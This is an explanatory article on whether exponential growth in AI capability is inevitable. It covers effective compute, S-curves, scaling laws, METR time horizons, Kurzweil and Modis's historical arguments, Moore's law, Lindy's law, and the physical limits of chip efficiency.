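# Is exponential growth in AI capability inevitable? Hardware limits, software gains and the S-curve objection

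## What is growing, and what "inevitable" would mean

Since about 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at a fairly regular pace. On some measures the improvement has been close to exponential growth, in which the measured quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period and forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters disagree about whether this growth has to continue. Some expect better software to sustain it when hardware progress slows, while others expect it to level off in an S-curve.

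Part of the disagreement comes from the word "exponential", which people apply to at least four things. One is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Another is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when a method needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. The third is scores on tests of what the systems can do, and the fourth is economic effect, such as revenue, output and hours of work saved. These affect one another, but exponential growth in compute doesn't guarantee exponential growth in test scores, let alone in economic output.

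### Effective compute

A company that trains a model can get a better result by using more operations or by making better use of each one. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new training method matches an old one with half the operations. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method, is 2, and for this purpose every chip the company already owns now does the work of two. Physical compute splits further, by plain arithmetic, into money and what money buys:

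physical compute = spending × operations per dollar

So effective compute is the product of spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and the growth factors multiply too. Take some round numbers, invented for illustration: spending triples each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations each year, and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 times a year. If one or two of the factors go flat, this much remains:

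| What stops growing (invented numbers) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9× | 3.8 months | about 59,000× |
| Operations per dollar | 6× | 4.6 months | about 7,800× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 4.5× | 5.5 months | about 1,800× |
| Spending | 3× | 7.6 months | 243× |
| Spending and operations per dollar | 2× | 12 months | 32× |

The claim that software can sustain growth is therefore arithmetically sound. Even with flat hardware, effective compute in this example still doubles every year, which is exponential growth. But a 32-fold increase is far smaller than a 59,000-fold one, and an argument that growth will continue is often used as if it showed that growth will continue at the present pace.

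Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't depend on one another, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. The size of some efficiency gains also depends on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain in language models to a change of architecture that pays off far more in large training runs than in small ones. If that pattern holds generally, an end to compute growth would also slow efficiency growth.

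### Three growth curves

Write X for the growing quantity and t for time. Exponential growth is

X(t) = X₀ · e^(rt)

where X₀ is the starting value and r the growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/r and never changes. The amount added per year keeps rising, but the percentage stays the same.

An S-curve (also "sigmoid") starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve:

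X(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling and t₀ is the date at which X reaches half of it. The relative growth rate of X is r(1 − X/K). At 1% of the ceiling, X grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it still grows at 90% of that rate. Growth per period rises until X reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then falls. The early part of a logistic curve therefore looks very like an exponential and gives little indication of where the ceiling is. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that small differences in early data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

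In superexponential growth the growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shorten. A common form makes the rate increase with the quantity, as r·X^ε with ε above zero, which gives

X(t) = X₀ / (1 − ε·r·X₀^ε·t)^(1/ε)

The bottom of that fraction reaches zero at a definite date, and there X becomes infinite. For example, if the first doubling takes ten months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit inside 100 months, because 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … adds up to 100. No physical quantity can become infinite, so something has to interrupt such a curve before that date. (Some superexponential curves keep steepening without ever reaching infinity.) For AI, people usually propose a software feedback loop as the mechanism, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, which leads to better AI systems without added hardware.

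### What more compute buys

A scaling law is an empirical formula that gives a model's prediction error as a function of compute, model size and data. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and the error, or "loss", measures how badly they do it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. One of them, E, is the error that would remain even with an unlimited number of parameters and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

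Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If a developer enlarges model and data in balance, the removable part of the error falls as a small power of compute. With an illustrative power of 0.1, halving the removable error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 1,000. Equal reductions also require increasingly large multiples of compute. Cutting the removable error from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 2.9 times the compute, and cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 multiplies that by about 3.2. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying, which is why the growth factor of effective compute matters so much. If developers added the same amount of compute each year, the error would fall by less each year.

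Scaling laws have held over a wide range of model sizes, but they are fits to past training runs and could fail outside that range. Efficiency estimates based on these laws need similar care. Ho and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as equivalent to increasing model size and training data by a constant factor each year. They estimate the size of this factor but assume that it is constant, and some variants in which progress changed the scaling-law exponents α and β fitted about as well.

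### Measuring capability

No formula converts a drop in prediction error into a gain in ability. Two measures of ability dominate the debate, and they work quite differently.

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on self-contained tasks. An AI agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success to task length, then finds the length at which predicted success is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

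A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work.

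A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Single benchmarks are poor for long trends because early models score near zero and later ones near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale with the equation

score = σ(a(C − D))

in which C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, a the steepness of the benchmark, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

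Scores on a single benchmark tend to follow an S-curve over time because they can't exceed 100%. The equation also shows why this is a bad argument that AI capability will follow an S-curve, since the 100% limit comes from the test and the ECI has no maximum score.

A more awkward problem, for optimists and sceptics alike, is that the same models, over the same years, improved linearly on one scale and exponentially on another. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. But *Rosetta Stone* also found that the time horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on that scale, so every gain of about 0.19 units doubles the time horizon.

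Neither scale is obviously the natural one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares index points to IQ points, whose spacing comes from the statistical model, so equal gaps need not be equal amounts of intelligence. Claims such as "AI capability is growing exponentially" and "AI progress is speeding up" therefore need a unit before anyone can check them, because a change of scale can turn a curved trend into a straight line. Employers at least care about hours of human work, which is some reason to prefer that unit.

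### Economic effect

Even hours can mislead an employer, though, because the benchmark tasks are tidy. On METR's 16-point scale of "messiness", the longer tasks in its original suite averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of these require judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

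Benchmark results can improve for a while even when AI slows down real work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI tools made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Early in 2026 METR estimated a real speedup of about 20%, as The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?*. By then the time horizon had been climbing exponentially for years. Using data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI completes in real work at these companies are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. The trend still describes benchmark performance, but these findings weaken the case for reading it as a forecast of output.

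One reason to expect some gap is that if AI does half of a job instantly, the whole job goes only twice as fast, and making the AI better at that half doesn't speed it up any further. Faster growth has to come from handing over more of the job.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Somebody who calls exponential growth inevitable may mean that it follows from a law of technology. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closest to this view with his "law of accelerating returns", which says that new technologies get past whatever barriers the old ones run into. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the computer scientists who wrote a standard textbook on AI, say that historically, improvement in a particular area accelerates at first and then levels off. An S-curve sceptic who insists that AI *must* level off soon is also appealing to a law, and needs the same sort of historical evidence as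 Kurzweil.

A more modest meaning is that growth will continue unless something stops it. Most extrapolation works this way, and its practitioners tend to be careful about it. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in the spring of 2026 that she wasn't sure how long the trend would last. But this meaning commits a forecaster to very little until somebody lists the things that might stop growth and weighs them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to do this with four scenarios for 2030, starting from the AI of 2025: progress stalls, slows, continues at its rapid pace, or accelerates. It judged all four plausible. In the slower scenarios, the causes are diminishing returns, shortages of hardware, data or energy, and investors losing patience. In the fastest, AI contributes heavily to its own development. A stall looks less likely now than when the OECD wrote. In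 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, that estimate covers only about a year at one company, which is too little to show how progress will go through 2030.

The strongest meaning of "inevitable" is that nobody could stop the growth even if they wanted to. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier rejects this: "I do not think the technology is creating itself." People fund the laboratories and build the data centres, and in his view talk of inevitability hides their choices. One can accept that growth continues by default and still agree with Lanier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors ("RSI",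 or recursive self-improvement) and sees no clear bottleneck in the way, but he also writes that the labs could choose to stop or that others could stop them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of his call, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among those who disagreed. Calls like this are good evidence that the people running the labs regard the pace as a matter of choice, but much weaker evidence that rival companies and governments could agree on a slower pace and keep to it.

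## What the history of other technologies shows

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known attempt to derive continued growth from history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. A method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip improves exponentially until its potential runs out, then levels off. By then, he argues, engineers have better tools because of the old method, and they use them to develop a new one that starts its own S-curve from a higher level. He concludes that the sum of all the curves keeps growing exponentially.

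Kurzweil's main evidence is computing. He plotted 49 famous machines by speed per $1,000, from the mechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Across these five technologies, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil expected gains from integrated circuits to run out by 2019 and listed possible successors, including three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes and optical computing.

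He also gives a small model. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power a dollar buys:

V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times V, growth becomes superexponential. Both results assume that a unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Growth can be slower than exponential if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and the model can't show whether they do.

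Computing kept getting cheaper after 2001 without the switch to a new technology that Kurzweil expected to drive the growth. People who have updated his chart use Nvidia's graphics chips for the recent years, and these are still integrated circuits, built to do many calculations at once. None of the successors he listed has replaced integrated circuits, although manufacturers now stack some chips in layers.

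His wider claim, about technology in general, is harder to check. In 2001 he wrote that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. Those 25 years have passed, but nobody can say whether he was right because he didn't say how to measure progress.

### Modis and the ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of S-curves for exponentials. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," he writes in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He is unimpressed by the good statistical fits Kurzweil reports, because the measure Kurzweil uses would also give a perfect score to two straight lines with quite different slopes.

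Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a chain of S-curves also has a ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form one larger S-curve, which levelled off when there were no more elements to find.

He then tries to estimate how much growth remains. Once a logistic curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by 15%, a gap most people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. To set an upper limit on the remaining growth, he has to assume that a process below 10% of its final size can't yet seriously affect society. He supports this assumption mainly with an analogy to tree seedlings, which rabbits can still eat, and with a few historical curves on which he marks the point of serious impact himself.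 Without the assumption, a smooth exponential could be at 10% of its ceiling or at a millionth of it.

Several of his forecasts can now be checked. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. The Intel processor he used as a check that year had about 3 billion; Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. He expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to stall for about a decade at around a third of the population, but by 2024 roughly two-thirds of the world was online. American oil production, one of his cleanest S-curves, stopped fitting the curve when drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and annual output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. The new method restarted growth, much as Kurzweil would have predicted.

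Modis's forecast for AIDS was more accurate. He fitted an S-curve to US data up to 1988, which put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths. The figures for the next ten years matched his forecast, while many others at the time predicted catastrophe. An S-curve suits an epidemic because the spread slows as fewer people are left to infect. Chips and oil wells have no equally simple mechanism that fixes the ceiling in advance.

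Kurzweil and Modis's longest-running dispute concerns milestones in history, such as the first cities, the printing press and the internet, which seem to come ever faster. Kurzweil used Modis's data as evidence for this, and Modis was unhappy with how he used it. Of the fourteen lists of milestones, one was Modis's guesswork and another used dates he had supplied. Kurzweil added a fifteenth, which was an average of thirteen others, and called them all independent. A blog post on The Technium also objects to the chart of these milestones. Both axes are logarithmic and time is counted back from the present, so a steadily accelerating series will appear to reach infinity "just about now", no matter when someone draws it.

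The exponential forecast predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none came, according to Modis in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. His logistic forecast put the next milestone at about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than he had forecast, and moved the following one to 2050–2052.

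In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now believes that change is at its historical peak and will soon slow down. He measures the change a milestone brings as one divided by the number of years until the next milestone. The last four gaps between milestones in his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest, so the predicted decline is entirely extrapolation. The prediction also depends on a list of events that Modis chose with help from Nobel laureates and, for 25 of the 128 underlying entries, ChatGPT.

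### The complexity brake and the patent counts

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argue that faster hardware is useless here without the right software, and that writing this software requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. Such understanding comes slowly because of what they call the "complexity brake": the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their example of a bird, whose flight couldn't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

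The argument is weakest where it moves from "understanding the brain is slow" to "AI will be slow". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the software in the argument: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can model systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scanning, as was Kurzweil, whose "most compelling scenario" was to copy the brain's design. Developers instead took a path closer to the third route, training large networks on text and getting capable systems whose workings they still can't fully explain.

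Of the three replies to Kurzweil, Allen's has held up least well as a claim about AI, although it remains unresolved because he was disputing a date of 2045. But the complexity brake looks reasonable as a description of research in general, and economists later measured a very similar effect in the chip industry.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons laboratory, thought technology as a whole was nearing its limit. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took a list of 7,198 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages and divided the number per year by world population. The fitted curve peaks in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018. On the same curve, innovation per head fell below its best Dark Age level in 2024, which is hard to take seriously. The list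 was also uneven, as he knew, with 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions.

His second measure was American patents per head, which peaked in 1916 and had recovered to 75% of that peak by 1999, according to Reason (2005). FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents*, a government data series, shows 83,911 patents of US origin in 1999 and 167,115 in 2019. The population grew by less than a fifth, so patents per head rose by about 70%, to roughly a quarter above the 1916 peak. They have probably fallen since. IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* gives 136,131 patents for US companies in 2025, down more than 5% from 2024, although the two sources assign patents to countries differently.

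Neither the rise nor the fall in patents directly measures invention. Some companies now prefer trade secrets, and IBM deliberately cut its patents from more than 8,600 in 2021 to under 2,200 in 2025.

A newer dataset also contradicts Huebner's first measure. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia. Innovations per head rose enormously over the very long run, and in the United States they climbed for two centuries, including the whole period of Huebner's supposed decline. In Britain they stagnated after the Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they fell after the Second World War. The data stop in 1999 and depend on what Wikipedia's editors thought worth an article, so they don't prove that innovation is still accelerating. But Huebner's peak is poor evidence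 of a universal limit, because it disappears when a different list of innovations is used.

### The effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the comparison AI forecasters use most often, and the trend did last. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He forecast that this would continue for another ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Over 20 years, that change reduces the projected growth from a factor of about a million to a factor of about a thousand.

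Chipmakers then organised themselves around the forecast. A new generation of chips needs optical equipment, chemicals and design software from many suppliers at about the same time, and a supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. From the early 1990s the American industry published roadmaps setting out what each part of the process had to achieve by which year for the doubling to continue. An international version followed and ran until 2016. Companies aimed for these dates because they expected their customers and rivals to do the same, which helped make the forecast come true. Randy Isaac of IBM called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". The roadmaps make this a more believable explanation for the regular timing than the deeper cause favoured by Kurzweil, who quotes Isaac's view and rejects it.

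Meeting the targets also became steadily more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

One study found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the percentage growth each researcher produces, fell by about 6.8% a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in roughly four decades. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers.

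The chip industry's history fits poorly with Kurzweil's model, in which growth speeds up as resources increase. An 18-fold increase in researchers only kept the industry's growth rate steady.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an economics blogger's comment on an early draft of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions the word "harder" and asks why anyone should treat exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. With 18 times the staff, each researcher now adds nearly two million times as much. The arithmetic is right, and it is a fair reason not to call today's researchers unproductive. But exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so percentage growth, which Bloom and colleagues measure, is the relevant quantity for predicting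 whether it will continue. Their 2017 working paper concludes that large increases in research effort sustained exponential growth by making up for falling productivity. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their evidence alongside other studies and finds the same tendency in a wide range of fields.

If AI research behaves similarly, its growth will last only as long as research effort keeps multiplying, whether that effort comes from people or AI systems.

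### A record nobody paid to break

The official speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 spy plane reached about 3,530 km/h. For decades before that, aircraft speed had looked like a good example of Kurzweil's chain, as jets replaced propellers and the record kept climbing.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives two reasons why aircraft speed records stopped rising after the SR-71: the last type of engine had reached its limit, and there was too little economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. The second reason probably matters more. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, flew about twice as fast as the SR-71's later record, so higher speeds were physically possible. But rocket planes had too few uses to justify their cost. A series of S-curves can therefore end because nobody will buy the next technology.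 That is less likely for AI in the short run because it has plenty of buyers at the moment, but each new generation also needs a larger investment than the one before.

### Turns that forecasters called too early

Alexander mocks people who respond to every rising curve by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but objects that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time they are writing. He gives two examples unrelated to AI and a third from early 2026, an S-curve forecast of AI time horizons that the next model release exceeded.

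The first of these is solar power. Year after year, official projections showed annual installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. Alexander attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA says its scenarios show the consequences of particular policies, such as those governments have already adopted or announced, and aren't forecasts. This partly defends the projections, because a scenario that assumes fixed policies will repeatedly come out too low if governments keep strengthening their support for solar power. However, many readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and as forecasts they were badly wrong.

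The second is the United Nations' population projections. The UN repeatedly expected falling birth rates to slow their decline or stop falling, but the decline often continued. Again the projection had some basis, since fertility had levelled off or recovered in several rich countries after falling very low. Alexander notes that the turn may finally have come in South Korea, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. Birth rates have a roughly known floor, since they can't fall below zero, but the UN's demographers still couldn't tell when the decline would slow.

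### Lindy's law

Alexander suggests using Lindy's law when people have no idea what drives a trend. Under this law, a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current run of AI progress from 2019, which gives seven years so far and about seven more to come, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

The calculation assumes that an observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After seven years, the trend's total life exceeds x years only if that fraction is below 7/x, which has probability 7/x (a Pareto distribution with exponent 1). The chance that the trend lasts at least nine years in total is therefore 7/9, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or about 22%. The median remaining life is seven years. The average is infinite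 because the probability of very long trends falls too slowly as their length increases.

Both inputs are open to dispute. With a years of trend behind us and an exponent k, the chance of an end within two years is 1 − (a/(a + 2))^k:

| When the trend began | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 (1 year) | 42% | 67% | 89% |
| 2019 (7 years) | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 2012 (14 years) | 6% | 13% | 23% |

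Any of these dates is defensible. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. The estimated chance of the trend ending within two years is two in three for the recent faster trend and one in eight for deep learning as a whole. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI, so the exponent is a guess too.

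The assumption that we are observing AI trends at a random moment is also doubtful. Most people began to argue about these trends because they had become dramatic, and dramatic moments may not be spread evenly over a trend's life.

Lindy's law also leaves out anything known about causes. By 1976 aircraft speed records had been rising for about 70 years, and the formula would have given a less than 3% chance that the climb would end within two years. Anyone who had looked at the budgets for faster aircraft could have made a better forecast, although testing the rule at the moment a trend stopped is a little unfair. Alexander says that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it, and he recommends Lindy's law only to people who refuse to try. The rule works well as a reply to someone who is sure that AI progress is about to stop but can't say why, but the 22% figure shouldn't be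 used for planning.

### How people choose the comparison cases

These examples aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often exponential trends continue. Kurzweil plotted famous computers, which are often famous because they were fast. Modis is interested in saturation and collects curves that saturate. Alexander lists only forecasters who expected a slowdown too soon, though many forecasts, including Kurzweil's milestones, were wrong in the other direction. Technologies that stalled early rarely appear in any collection because they never produced a curve worth plotting.

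A fair count of how such trends turn out would require someone to choose a large set of them before the outcomes were known, and then wait. Even then, it would be unclear which of them resemble AI, because trends in chip density, birth rates and the speed of spy planes have little in common.

Single cases can still refute a general law. Aircraft speed shows that a successor technology doesn't always arrive, and American oil shows that a good S-curve fit doesn't guarantee a ceiling. Moore's law continued while the industry could increase its research effort and customers would pay for the results, and the aircraft speed record stopped rising when customers wouldn't pay for faster planes. These cases suggest watching the equivalent quantities for AI, which are chips, electricity, money and research effort, all of which people can measure directly.

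## Limits on chips, electricity, money and data

Compute could stop growing because chips stop improving, or because companies can't build, power or pay for enough of them. These limits are separate, though arguments about a "hardware wall" often treat them as one. A company can multiply its compute for years using the same chips if it can keep buying more of them, and even better chips are little use without the electricity to run them.

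### Why smaller transistors stopped making chips faster

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch charges or drains a little of the silicon and wiring around it. The power this takes is roughly

power = N × a × C × V² × f

Here N is the number of transistors, a is the fraction that switch in each tick of the chip's clock, C is the capacitance of each transistor (the charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

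In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor. If the factor is 0.7, each transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast because the transistors switch sooner. Multiplying the changes in capacitance, voltage squared and clock speed (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4) shows that the power per transistor falls by about half. The chip therefore gives off the same heat as before while making about 2.8 times as many switches a second. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, held for about three decades.

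It ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage couldn't keep falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and a chip with a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. But a transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts below the threshold cuts the current by a factor of ten at best, so lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts lets ten times as much current leak through a transistor that is supposed to be off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites measurements showing that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power when the features on a chip were a micrometre across to roughly 10% when they were a tenth of that size.

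With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor almost unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1). Twice as many transistors in the same area then give off twice the heat. Designers avoided this extra heat by giving up the higher clock speeds. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, while Nvidia's H100, the 2022 AI chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, runs at 1.83 GHz.

Engineers later fixed much of the leakage by building transistors with a raised fin. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked like older flat ones, they would waste about 520 of the chip's 700 watts. Fin-shaped transistors can cut this to about a hundredth of a watt. But they didn't restart Dennard scaling. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected a drop only to about 0.6.

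### What has improved AI chips since

AI suffered less from this than most software because a neural network consists largely of multiplications that don't depend on one another. A chip can do many thousands of them at once, even at a modest clock speed. Chip designers have exploited this in several ways, some of which give only a one-time gain.

Lower precision is the clearest case of a gain that runs out. Developers used to store each number in a network with 32 bits, then found that 16, then 8, and for some purposes 4 were enough. Halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so going from 32 bits to 4 multiplied it by about eight. Only two more halvings are possible, because they would leave one bit per number, and Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

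Specialised circuits can also be introduced only once, though designers can still trim what surrounds them. Nvidia's tensor cores, for example, multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step, which spreads the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions over many multiplications. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock tick. Perhaps a third of them serve that purpose, and a bare multiplier needs only about 4,800, so the chip uses roughly ten times as many transistors as the bare circuit. Most of the extra transistors provide control and the flexibility to run different kinds of program.

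Chip packages can keep getting larger and memory faster, but this costs more. Nvidia's recent chips join two pieces of silicon in one package, which improves performance, but the buyer pays for both pieces. The capacity of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, is also growing. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about double the H200's 141.

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) wrote that silicon transistors couldn't get much smaller, and recommended looking to software and chip design instead. Despite its name, a "3-nanometre" process places neighbouring transistor gates 48 nanometres apart. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

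Buyers of AI chips have been getting much more performance for their money. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. But growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began to sell late in 2024. Twelve quarters with one large jump are weak evidence of a trend. In Epoch AI's longer series, which goes back to the early 2010s, performance per dollar grew by 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

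### How far chips are from physical limits

Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 spends about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules on a 16-bit operation, which would be enough to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

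Ordinary chips will never get close to that figure. A transistor that held a bit with the minimum energy would constantly lose it to random heat, so reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Wires are an even bigger obstacle, because moving a bit across a chip means charging a wire, and the capacitance of wires per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022.

Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit for CMOS, the standard technology for making chips, by adding up two costs:

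energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × V²)

They gave each input a range and drew many random combinations from these ranges. An operation on 4-bit numbers, for example, might need between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, and the supply voltage might fall as low as 0.1 volts. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100 once they had adjusted for its 16-bit numbers. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would be unsurprising.

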